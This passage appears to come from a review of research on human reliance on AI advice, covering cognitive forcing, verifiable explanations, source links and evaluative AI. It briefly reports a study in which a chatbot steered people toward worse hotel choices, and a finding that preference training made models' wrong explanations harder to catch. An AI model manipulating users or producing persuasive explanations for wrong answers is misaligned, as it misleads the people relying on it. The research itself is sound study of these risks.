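Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than simple explanations (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64). They also rated the forcing designs slightly lower for trust and preference, but these differences were not significant. When the advice was wrong, people tended to do worse with designs they liked and trusted more. A company that chooses the interface its users say they prefer could therefore end up with one that does little to protect them from the AI's mistakes.

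### Need for cognition

Buçinca and colleagues suspected that forcing would mainly help people who like to think hard, a trait psychologists call need for cognition and measure with a questionnaire. The researchers used a four-item version and split participants at the median score.

When the advice was wrong, forcing raised the share of high scorers who got both steps right from 2% to 11%. Among low scorers the share rose from 3% to 6%, an increase that was not statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing could widen the gap between the two groups, since high scorers already did better on the task.

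The evidence for this is mixed. On the simpler question of what to remove, accuracy when the advice was wrong rose significantly in both groups, from 8% to 29% for high scorers and from 9% to 26% for low scorers. The groups were analysed separately, and a significant gain in one group and a non-significant gain in the other does not establish that the gains differ.

High scorers also disliked forcing more. Their trust in the AI fell from 3.89 to 3.56 out of 5, while low scorers' trust stayed at 3.93. Buçinca and colleagues therefore suggest that people less inclined to think hard might accept, and might need, stricter forcing.

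### Better judgement or less reliance

Cognitive forcing could reduce overreliance simply by making people reject more advice, whether or not it is correct. This is harmful when the AI is usually right. In the used-car experiment, participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of cases, and *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports that about two thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice.

The meal experiment's results allow a rough check. The AI was right about three quarters of the meals, so

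accuracy with right advice = (accuracy on all meals − 0.25 × accuracy with wrong advice) ÷ 0.75

For the choice of what to remove, this gives scores of about 72% with simple explanations and 67% with forcing when the advice was right. People without AI scored about 40% on the same meals. Forcing therefore lowered scores by about 5 percentage points when the advice was right and raised them by 19 when it was wrong. Because right advice was three times as common, the overall gain was only about one point (0.25 × 19 − 0.75 × 5).

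Forcing probably helped people tell good advice from bad, although the figures are averages with margins of error of several points. If it had only made people ignore the AI at random, and they then did as well as people without AI, they would have had to ignore it for about 46% of the meals to raise their accuracy with wrong advice from 8% to 27%. Their accuracy with right advice would then have dropped to about 57%, well below the 67% they seem to have achieved.

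Whether forcing is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right. If the gain and loss stayed the same, forcing would reduce people's overall accuracy with any AI that was right more than about 79% of the time. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, accuracy would fall by two to three percentage points.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested the trade-off using advice from GPT-4o. They asked 400 people to answer LSAT questions and to estimate the number of beans or sweets in photographed jars. Everyone answered before seeing the advice, so the experiment tested what other interventions add to answering first. One group saw a disclaimer, one saw highlights on words where the model's uncertainty was high, and one got an "implicit answer", which gave hints and left people to work out the answer.

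The implicit answer is the closest of these to cognitive forcing. It made people better at keeping their own right answers, but they took significantly longer and became less willing to accept good advice. Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and it did so only on the LSAT questions. In some conditions, people also became more confident after wrongly accepting or rejecting advice. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) takes these results as evidence that friction can change how much people rely on an AI without making them better at judging its advice.

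Some evidence also suggests that answering first makes people stick to their own answers. Spillner and colleagues found that the longer people spent on their first answer, the less likely they were to switch to the AI's, although that time could also reflect something else, such as how hard the case was.

### Forcing with language models

Language models often produce a whole draft or plan, which takes much more checking than a single answer. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review GPT-4o's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the tasks contained a planted error, such as a missing or illogical step. Before giving their verdict, some participants had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and a control group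 did neither.

The study did not successfully replicate the meal experiment. People who looked for assumptions overlooked fewer errors than people who answered the what-if questions, but neither group differed significantly from the control group. Looking for assumptions was associated with the highest accuracy in the raw figures, but with lower odds of a correct verdict than no forcing (odds ratio 0.45) after the researchers adjusted for the task and participants' traits.

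Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, asked 34 people to write answers to questions from a company's staff, using a source document and suggestions from a language model. Making people write their own answer first improved the answers overall but did not significantly reduce the harm from "hallucinations" (statements the model makes up). It also did not prevent some people from writing a correct answer and then adding the AI's text to the end, even when the two contradicted each other. This error cannot occur when people choose between fixed options.

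Requiring extra effort may even make a simple warning less effective. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people talked to a chatbot that steered them towards poor choices, such as a more expensive hotel with a lower rating. Without any protection, they followed its recommendations 71.7% of the time. This fell to 53.7% with a warning they could dismiss. When they had to write a response to the warning, it was 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either of the other figures. The groups were small, and the study tested resistance to manipulation rather than explanations. *AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues (2026) on mental health emergencies, in which forcing failed to counteract biased advice.

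*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments in which showing people only part of an explanation, and having them work out the rest, reduced overreliance. One task was finding the shortest path through a network (264 people) and the other was correcting spelling and grammar (210 people). *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites evidence that questions designed to make people reason about a language model's answer can help them notice flawed claims. But de Jong (2026) points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that researchers have mostly tested cognitive forcing in single sessions. It is therefore unclear whether people keep thinking harder after weeks of use or learn to click through without thinking.

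### Paying people to think

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, argue that overreliance can be a sensible response to the way people are paid. Suppose a worker earns a reward γ for a right answer, pays a penalty β for a wrong one, and bears a cost λ in time and effort if she solves the case herself. Write P(AI) for the AI's chance of being right and P(H) for hers. She does best to accept the advice whenever

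P(AI) ≥ P(H) − λ ÷ (γ + β)

With a reward of 6, a penalty of 4 and an effort cost of 1, the last term is 0.1. If she has an 80% chance of being right, she is better off accepting advice from any AI that is right at least 70% of the time. She overrelies even though she knows exactly how good the AI is, so a better explanation would not change her decision unless it also saved her effort. The next section covers ways to do that. Holstein and colleagues instead propose a bonus for right answers that people work out themselves. A bonus of λ ÷ P(H), or 1.25 in this example, removes the bias.

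An experiment tested the idea with 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or solved the image themselves. One group earned 6p for each right answer. A second earned 3p, plus a fixed bonus of 3p if they had chosen to solve the image. A third earned 3p, plus a bonus of 6p that applied only when the AI's confidence was low.

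| | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve the image, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Right, all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Right, images that people classify better than the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

The fixed bonus mostly led people to pursue the bonus itself. Some who gave the AI's answer had no doubt reached it independently, but others wrote that they chose to solve images on which they already agreed with the AI, for the money. With the targeted bonus, people did better on the images where human judgement was most useful, but they were less willing to accept the AI's answer where the AI was stronger (52.3%, down from 73.4%) and completed fewer images.

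The targeted bonus produced an overall gain of one percentage point, or 0.09 standard deviations. The paper reports this gain as highly significant, but an ordinary comparison of two groups of 60 people would not detect a difference that small, so the result seems to depend on how the analysis weighted participants. The experiment cannot show whether payment works better than friction, because it had no forcing condition. It also showed people only confidence scores, not explanations.

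### What closer attention can reveal

Forcing is meant to make people look harder at the explanation, which helps only if the explanation contains some sign that the advice is bad. In the meal experiment, it always did. Whenever the AI was wrong, it had failed to recognise the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, so that ingredient was missing from its list. For example, given a photo of chicken, broccoli and rice, the AI might list only chicken and broccoli, and advise replacing the broccoli. Anyone who compares the list with the photo will see that the rice is missing. The explanation has a visible gap exactly when the advice is wrong, even though it is consistent with the advice and everything in it may be true.

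Visible faults of this kind make people more careful. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. But many explanations have no visible faults. In the first round of the student experiment, the researchers chose the advice in advance and then calculated which facts would support it, so the highlights backed wrong advice as well as right. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, the arguments for wrong LSAT answers were written to be persuasive. Making people study such an argument could increase overreliance.

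Closer attention could also do harm when the advice is right but the explanation is wrong. Suppose the AI correctly advises replacing the rice, but its list includes a potato that is not on the plate. Someone in a hurry accepts the advice and gets the right answer, while someone who has to study the list notices the potato, decides the AI has misread the photo, and may stick with her own wrong choice. People whose first answer was wrong, who most need the advice, would also be most at risk, because people whose answer the AI confirms tend to skip the explanation.

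None of these forcing experiments tested that combination. In the meal experiment, the list of ingredients was faulty only when the advice was wrong. The bird study came closest, since everyone answered before seeing the AI's advice and some of the right advice came with a wrong explanation. But it had no group that saw the advice straight away, so it cannot show whether answering first makes a wrong explanation more or less harmful.

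## Making advice easier to check

Cognitive forcing makes advice harder to accept without thinking. Designers can also reduce the time and effort a person needs to check whether the advice is right. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that many earlier explanations failed because they barely reduced this effort. For example, checking a written argument for an LSAT answer takes about as much work as answering the question.

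### When a check is worth the effort

Like Holstein and colleagues, Vasconcelos and colleagues treat overreliance as a choice. A person can accept the advice with almost no effort, or she can engage with the task, either by solving it herself or by checking the AI's answer. She picks whichever seems to offer more for the effort. They describe this in words, but a simple inequality captures it. She checks the advice when

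q × d × v > c

Here q is the chance that the advice is wrong, d is the chance that a check would reveal the error, v is what she gains by replacing a wrong answer with a right one, and c is the verification cost. Her own estimate of each is what counts.

Suppose she is finding her way through mazes with an AI that is wrong 20% of the time. A check catches 90% of its errors, and correcting one is worth 50 cents to her. The expected gain from checking is 0.2 × 0.9 × 50, or 9 cents. With some invented costs, she would behave like this:

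| Maze | What she sees | Cost of checking | Does she check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Advice alone | 2 cents | Yes |
| Easy | Advice and a highlighted path | 1 cent | Yes |
| Hard | Advice alone | 15 cents | No |
| Hard | Advice and a path described in words | 12 cents | No |
| Hard | Advice and a highlighted path | 4 cents | Yes |

An explanation changes whether the user checks the advice only if it lowers the cost of checking from above 9 cents to below 9 cents. She checks the easy maze even without an explanation, and the written path through the hard maze is still too much work to follow.

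Whether she checks also depends on the stakes and the AI's accuracy. If correcting an error were worth only 10 cents, the expected gain would fall to 1.8 cents, and she would check only the easy maze with the highlighted path. If the AI were wrong just 2% of the time, the gain would be 0.9 cents and she would check nothing. That may be reasonable for her, but v includes only her own gain. When a doctor accepts wrong advice, much of the harm falls on the patient.

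The inequality also assumes that a check never leads her to reject right advice. Whether that is true depends on the explanation.

### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to work out which of four exits could be reached from the start of a maze. A simulated AI named one exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Participants learned whether each answer was right during practice, but got no feedback after that.

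Some participants saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw a highlighted path to the exit it named. The path was correct when the advice was right, but went through a wall when the advice was wrong. A path through a wall is consistent with the advice, because it leads to the named exit, but it misrepresents the maze, so anyone who follows it far enough will find the mistake.

The first experiment varied the size of the maze. The highlighted path made no measurable difference to overreliance in easy mazes (10 by 10 squares) or medium ones (25 by 25), although the researchers had expected it to help in the medium ones. In hard mazes (50 by 50), it reduced overreliance and made people more accurate.

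In the second experiment, a new group got the path as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right". This gave them the same information as the highlighted path, but they had to trace the route themselves. They accepted wrong advice more often than people with the highlighted path, in both medium and hard mazes, and about as often as people with no explanation. The hard-to-use explanation therefore neither reduced nor increased overreliance, whereas in the hotel review study even random highlights made people accept more advice.

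The third experiment made the AI's mistakes more obvious. In one design the path stopped at the wall, and in another it continued beyond the wall in blue. Nobody who saw the blue line accepted wrong advice, but this group had only 15 people, and the researchers compared them with participants from the earlier experiments. Seeing a blue line is also close to being told that the advice is wrong. Software that could detect the illegal move could withhold the advice instead.

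In the fourth experiment, 114 people solved hard mazes for a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents per correct answer. They accepted wrong advice less often when the bonus was higher, and the highlighted path again reduced overreliance.

The fifth study measured how much pay people would give up for an explanation, and found that they gave up more when the explanation saved them more work. Each of 76 participants chose repeatedly between a maze with advice alone, which paid 100 credits, and a maze with advice and an explanation, which paid less. After every choice, the smaller payment moved towards the amount at which the participant found the two options equally attractive. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written one.

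These results fit the cost-benefit account well, but they come from nearly ideal conditions. The explanation had a visible fault exactly when the advice was wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues chose such "perfect" explanations deliberately, so that explanation quality would not affect the results, and left open how well imperfect explanations would work. They also note that heatmaps and similar methods give only partial information about a model, whereas a path shows every step to the answer.

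### Fok and Weld's argument

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation can produce complementary performance only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. When it does, the person can check the answer more quickly than she could find one herself. She accepts the answers that pass and solves the remaining problems herself.

Computer scientists know many problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. For example, it can take an extremely long search to decide whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points match, but you can check a finished colouring by looking at each link once.

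If a person can verify every answer perfectly, and her own success doesn't depend on whether the AI was right, then

team accuracy = a + (1 − a) × h

where a is the AI's accuracy and h is hers. Fok and Weld give the example of a person who is right 80% of the time and an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Together they reach 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%. With verifiable answers, even a very poor adviser can help.

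Few tasks in XAI research are like this. Fok and Weld compare two tasks in which the AI highlights text to explain its answer. In the first, the AI answers "Ulm" when asked where Einstein was born and highlights a sentence in a trusted article that gives his birthplace, so the reader can check the answer by reading that sentence. In the second, the AI wrongly calls a film review positive and highlights the praise at the beginning. The reader has to finish the review to find the criticism, as with a similar review that Bansal and colleagues describe. A prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend is even harder to check. An explanation can list the defendant's age and past convictions, but checking can't reveal what the defendant will do.

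Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from published experiments. In 21, the explanations did not let people verify the AI's advice, and the teams did not achieve complementary performance. In five, including the mazes, the explanations did allow verification and the teams succeeded. In the other three, including the review and LSAT tasks of Bansal and colleagues, the teams succeeded with or without explanations. The pattern is clear, but the results were already known when Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification. The five tasks with verifiable advice also differed from the others in other ways.

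By this argument, an explanation's faithfulness matters little for a single decision. If an AI guesses an answer and then produces a valid proof of it, the proof does not reflect how the AI reached the answer, but a person can still use it to check the answer. A complete list of a large model's numerical weights would be faithful but nearly useless to that person. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may still help people learn over time what an AI is good at, and help developers find faults.

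The strongest reply is that information can improve a decision without settling it. Guo, Ustun and Hullman count an explanation as valuable if it leads to better decisions on average. Their model also allows for people who know things the AI doesn't, such as a doctor who can see the patient. Suppose an AI warns of heart trouble, and the explanation shows that the main reason is a high pulse. If the doctor knows the patient has just run up the stairs, the explanation gives her a good reason to doubt the warning, though it doesn't prove the warning wrong.

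Fok and Weld accept that an explanation can expose a mistake by being implausible, as when an AI diagnoses lung cancer from a scan but highlights a mark outside the lung. They think such cases are too rare to help much, because AI systems often make mistakes for plausible reasons. They also allow for partial verification, such as a path that covers 90% of a maze and so still saves most of the work. But if every useful hint counts as partial verification, the claim that only verifiable explanations help becomes very hard to disprove. It would be more useful for designers to ask how much work an explanation saves someone checking the advice.

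Appropriate reliance is also harder to define when outcomes are uncertain. Fok and Weld imagine two identical loan applications that receive identical advice from the AI. One borrower repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, the bank clerk should have followed the advice in the first case and rejected it in the second, though she had no way to tell them apart. Fok and Weld instead call reliance appropriate when a person follows the AI in cases where it can be expected to do better than she would. This is fairer to the clerk, but it requires a good estimate of how accurate she and the AI each are on that kind of case.

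### Explanations and sources from language models

Language models usually give reasons for their answers without being asked. These reasons may help a person check an answer, or they may just make it more convincing. Many systems also link to sources, which let people check the answer against something the model did not write.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* compared explanations and links in an experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The researchers picked questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly. For each question, participants saw one response from a fictional model called Theta, which was right half the time. The response included an explanation, three links, both or neither.

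| What Theta's response included | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

(The last column is the average of people's accuracy with right and wrong answers.)

With explanations, people followed more of Theta's answers, both right and wrong, while with sources alone they followed more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Because the questions were chosen to be difficult, people given only the answer followed Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right. They did better only when they had sources. Adding an explanation to the sources seems to have undone much of the benefit, since people then followed 76.9% of wrong answers instead of 68.2%.

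Explanations also made participants less curious. When Theta was wrong, they wanted to ask a follow-up question 65.3% of the time if it gave only its answer, but 27.6% of the time if it added an explanation. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* suggests that sources make answers easier to check, while explanations may make an answer feel complete without helping people judge it.

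However, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link to a source, and people opened at least one in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. The links may not have caused the whole difference, because people chose whether to click, and those who did also spent about twice as long on the question. Although the sources were mostly accurate and relevant, nearly two thirds of the people who opened one still followed Theta's wrong answer.

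Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, so people could spot the mistake without consulting another source. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share just under half. People still followed 69.7% of these answers, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. The contradictions arose by chance in three particular questions, so something else about those questions may have contributed to the difference.

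### Putting the evidence within reach

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made sources easier to open. They asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims, such as that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. The AI called each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Participants could open two documents the AI had used with one click, in the same window. They could then use the verdict or ask for more research.

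One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, based on passages from the documents. A second saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third saw only a sentence restating the verdict and certainty.

| | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict explained | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Uncertainty explained | 71.4% | 32.1% |
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% |

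The three groups did not differ significantly. Explanations did not increase overreliance, but they did not help people tell right verdicts from wrong ones either. Participants said they had based their decision on the documents in 67.8% of cases and on the AI's explanation in 51.8%. Almost two thirds opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. Participants checked far more than in the experiment with Theta, perhaps because they did not have to leave the page. But the tasks also differed, and Warren and colleagues had told participants that the documents were reasonably reliable.

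Participants with an explanation opened fewer documents. In the group without one, 83% of people opened everything, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two. They may have used the quoted passages to check the verdict faster, or they may have trusted the AI's account of the evidence. The second possibility would be risky with a model that quotes selectively. People who trusted the AI more also reported using its explanations more and the documents less. (The link between trust and reliance reported earlier from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* comes from this same experiment, which forms a chapter of that thesis.)

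Every group had the documents, so the experiment could not measure how much they contributed to the low rate of overreliance. People could also reject a verdict by asking for more research, without committing to the opposite answer. That probably made wrong verdicts easier to turn down, and it may be why people also declined about a quarter of the right ones.

### Measuring whether people could spot an error

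*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to score explanations. Its measure, error verifiability, is the degree to which an explanation lets a reader tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

To calculate the score, a rater first judges each answer without its explanation. This sorts the answers into four groups: right answers that the rater accepted, right answers that the rater rejected, wrong answers that the rater accepted and wrong answers that the rater rejected. A rater then judges the answers with their explanations. The score, called balanced verifiability, is the average of the four groups' accuracy in this second round:

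balanced verifiability = (accuracy in group 1 + group 2 + group 3 + group 4) ÷ 4

Each group counts equally towards the score, however many answers it contains. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and the rater accepts every answer in the second round. The rater's judgements are 90% accurate, but the score is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4, or 0.5, which is no better than guessing. If the explanations helped the rater catch 60% of the answers in each of the two wrong-answer groups and still accept 90% in each of the two right-answer groups, the score would be 0.75.

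Human judgements on this scale would be expensive, so Zhu and colleagues used three language models as raters. They compared the models' judgements with those of 19 students on 40 competition maths problems. Agreement was moderate (a kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The explanations did not help the students, who judged 83.6% of answers correctly without an explanation and 80.9% with one.

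Further training greatly improved the accuracy of two small models but hardly changed their verifiability. One stage, which trains a model towards responses that people prefer, even made some errors harder to detect. The rater first accepted some of one model's wrong answers to school maths problems. With the explanation, the rater caught 71.7% of such errors before that stage and 60.2% after it. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the training made explanations of wrong answers more fluent.

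Across seven models, the newest from 2025, the more accurate ones tended to have lower scores. This may be partly because a strong model's remaining mistakes are likely to be on hard problems. Sorting answers by the rater's first judgement only roughly corrects for difficulty.

Rewriting explanations in simpler language, a more formal style or numbered steps did not consistently help either, and on school maths it lowered the score for every model tested. Expressing doubt when the model had low confidence made little difference, because the models were often confident when wrong.

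Two methods worked, and both brought in information that was missing from the original explanation:

- For maths, "reflect-and-rephrase" compares the response with several other responses to the same question. A model then rewrites the explanation to point out where they disagree. This raised scores by 0.02 to 0.08 for all three models tested.
- For factual questions, "oracle-rephrase" has a stronger model check each claim and mark the doubtful ones in the text. This raised scores by 0.03 to 0.09.

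The first method did not carry over to factual questions, and on one set it lowered a model's score by 0.07. The second method needs a reliable fact-checker, which a system could also use to correct the answer. A person who relies on the fact-checker's marks is trusting a second AI to judge the first.

These results may not conflict with the maze experiments, where a change of format alone reduced overreliance. The highlighted path contained all the information needed to catch an error, and people only had to be willing to look. Tedium doesn't stop a language model from tracing a written path, so a test with language models as raters may miss much of the benefit that a clearer layout has for people. Zhu and colleagues did not test either rewriting method on people.

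### When a check of the explanation is a check of the advice

Making explanations easier to check improves decisions only if checking the explanation also checks the advice. This assumes that the advice is right when the explanation is sound and wrong when the explanation is faulty, and either assumption can fail while the other holds.

| Task and explanation | Does a sound explanation mean right advice? | Does a faulty explanation mean wrong advice? |
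|---|---|---|
| The maze experiments, with a path to one of four exits | Yes | Yes, because the researchers arranged it |
| Any other maze with one reachable exit, with a path to it | Yes | No, a different path may lead there |
| A maths problem, with a full derivation | Yes | No, a faulty derivation can end in the right answer |
| A factual question, with a passage that states the answer | Yes, if the source is right | No, another source may support the answer |
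| A bird photo, with a list of markings | Only if no other species has the same markings | No, one marking may be wrong and the species right |
| A review, with highlighted phrases | No, the rest may say the opposite | No |
| A loan or a prediction of reoffending, with the main factors | No, the outcome is uncertain | No |

In the first four rows, whenever the advice is wrong, there is a fault in the explanation or its source that someone can find, so making checks easier can expose more of the AI's mistakes. In the last two rows, the advice can be wrong even when every part of the explanation is true.

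The second half of the assumption is true only in the maze experiments. Elsewhere, whether it helps to reject advice with a faulty explanation depends on how often that advice is wrong. Fok and Weld add that even a person who doesn't reject a right answer because of its faulty explanation still has to solve the problem herself, so she saves no work. The maze experiments never paired right advice with a broken path, and none of Theta's explanations for right answers contradicted itself, so none of these experiments could measure how often people reject good advice because of a bad explanation.

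## Giving evidence instead of a recommendation

With cognitive forcing or easier checks, the person still has to accept or reject an answer that the AI has chosen. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) instead proposes "evaluative AI", in which the person decides which options to consider and the system gives evidence for and against each without choosing one.

Miller compares the two approaches to two friends, Bluster and Prudence, who have equally good judgement. Bluster tells you what to do and then why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would rather have, only three chose Bluster, although most AI decision support works like Bluster. However, the meal experiment suggests that the approach people prefer may not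 be the one that helps them.

### One diagnosis, two designs

Miller's example is a doctor examining a mark on a patient's back, which could be any of seven conditions. The two designs would take her through the case like this:

| Step | Recommendation and explanation | Evaluative AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system names one diagnosis, basal cell carcinoma (a skin cancer). | The system sets aside four unlikely diagnoses and highlights the other three. |
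| 2 | It lists the findings that support this diagnosis, such as scarring and occasional bleeding. | The doctor chooses a diagnosis to examine, such as basal cell carcinoma. |
| 3 | The doctor judges whether the explanation is convincing. | The system lists findings for it (location, colour, scarring, bleeding) and against it (asymmetric shape, itching, a recent change of colour). |
| 4 | She accepts or rejects the diagnosis. If she rejects it, she gets little help with the alternatives. | She examines the other diagnoses in the same way, then makes her own. |

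A doctor who is given a recommendation has to judge both what is wrong with the patient and whether the AI's reasoning is sound. Miller argues that conventional explanations mainly help the doctor judge the AI's reasoning, while evaluative AI helps the doctor work out what is wrong with the patient.

Miller bases the design on research showing that experts often think of a likely answer quickly and then test it. In a study of trainee anaesthetists by Rudolph, those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best decisions came from those who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. An explanation that only defends the AI's answer leaves that evidence out. In Miller's view, cognitive forcing only delays the AI's answer, and the system still explains nothing else.

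He recommends evaluative AI for important, infrequent decisions, where a person is accountable and has time to explore the options. For decisions made in large numbers, he accepts that recommendations may work better.

### Weight of evidence

To list evidence for and against a diagnosis, a system needs a measure of how much each finding counts. Several implementations use "weight of evidence", a measure that the statistician I. J. Good popularised:

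weight of evidence = log (P(finding if the hypothesis is true) ÷ P(finding if an alternative is true))

A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative one counts against it, and zero means that the finding makes no difference.

Suppose that 40% of basal cell carcinomas bleed, compared with 10% of the other marks the doctor might be looking at (these figures are invented). The weight of bleeding is then log (0.40 ÷ 0.10), which is log 4, or about 1.39 with natural logarithms. Bayes' rule gives its effect on the diagnosis:

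log odds after the finding = log odds before + weight of evidence

If a quarter of such marks are basal cell carcinomas, the odds start at 1 to 3. Bleeding multiplies them by four, to 4 to 3, or a probability of 57%. If itching occurs in 15% of basal cell carcinomas and 30% of the alternatives, its weight is log 0.5, or −0.69. Itching then halves the odds to 2 to 3, a probability of 40%.

Adding the weights works only if the findings are independent once the diagnosis is known. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) gives the general rule, in which the weight of the second finding depends on the first. If the marks that bleed are mostly the ones that scar, a system that gives both findings full weight counts much of the same evidence twice.

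Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, describe a seven-step scale from "decisive against" to "decisive in favour", so that people don't have to read logarithms. They also expect people to discount evidence that they know is irrelevant. For example, a doctor should ignore dense hair in a photo of a patient's skin, even if the model gives it a high weight. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a tool that produces weighted evidence of this kind from photographs, and demonstrates it on skin cancer.

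### Testing the design on house prices

Le and colleagues asked 302 people to judge whether the prices of 12 houses were low, medium or high. Participants saw six facts about each house, including its age, location and quality of construction. A model also judged the prices, and was wrong for half the houses. One group saw the model's answer and the weight of evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence, but not the answer or which price the evidence referred to. The third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, but not the model's answer.

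| | Answer and evidence for it | Evidence for the hidden answer | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the model's answer when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Gave a different answer when the model was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Average time for the task | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

Le and colleagues call the first two rows overreliance and underreliance. Two of the groups never saw the model's answer, so for them these figures measure only how often people happened to agree with it.

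People who saw a recommendation gave the model's answer for 82% of the houses it got right and 74% of those it got wrong, so they hardly distinguished between the two. For people who saw evidence on all three prices, the figures were 76% and 53%. They agreed with the model less often, mainly for the houses it got wrong. Some of this selectivity could have come from their own knowledge of houses, but the experiment could not show how much because nobody worked without AI.

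The Brier score takes account of confidence by averaging (confidence − result)² across answers, where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer given with 80% confidence scores 0.64, and a right one scores 0.04. The third group did significantly better than the other two, but the differences were small. Someone who put 50% on every answer would score 0.25 regardless of how many she got right, so confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in all three groups.

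The benefit also depends on the model being wrong so often. Compared with people who saw a recommendation, the third group was right 6.6 percentage points less often when the model was right, and avoided its mistakes 20.6 points more often. Even if the group had chosen the right price every time it avoided a mistake, the recommendation would have produced more right answers with any model that was right more than about 76% of the time.

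In a second study, Le and colleagues asked 95 people to explain their choices. Those who saw evidence on all three prices mentioned more often than the other groups that they had used it. They could also see when two prices had similar support, which a recommendation would have hidden. People who saw evidence for an unnamed price often ignored it and judged the house on their own.

### Arguing both sides of a claim

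With language models, designers can present evidence as arguments. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) divided 80 people into five groups of 16 and asked each person to decide whether 20 difficult claims were true. One group saw a ChatGPT explanation that included its verdict. Another saw two ChatGPT arguments side by side, one for the claim and one against it. The table gives accuracy for four of the groups, split by whether ChatGPT's verdict was right, even for groups that did not see the verdict.

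| What people saw | Verdict right | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |

Showing both sides raised accuracy by 21 percentage points when the verdict was wrong and lowered it by 14 when the verdict was right. By these figures, the two-sided design is better only with an AI that is right less than 60% of the time. ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims, so the design would have lowered overall accuracy by about six points. It was also no better than the Wikipedia passages, though with groups this small only a large difference would have shown up.

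People who saw both arguments most often decided by choosing the more convincing one. This method fails when the model generates a convincing argument for the wrong side. For example, one false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. The argument for the claim contained the same error, and the argument against it contained his correct rank, fifth. Readers could tell that one argument was false but not which, and some chose wrongly.

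Other arguments for the wrong side were easier to dismiss. ChatGPT argued against the true claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons by saying that it has 14, which confirms the claim. Sometimes both arguments supported the same answer, and people took this as a sign that the answer was right. These clues appeared because ChatGPT failed to argue for a falsehood, so a model that argues more skilfully might give readers fewer of them.

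Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, combined two-sided arguments with a conversation. They gave 192 people four questions each, on medicine, two areas of law and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Everyone answered, questioned a language model and answered again. Half first read the model's arguments for both answers. Their final answers were 73% accurate, compared with 69% for the others and 75% for the model alone.

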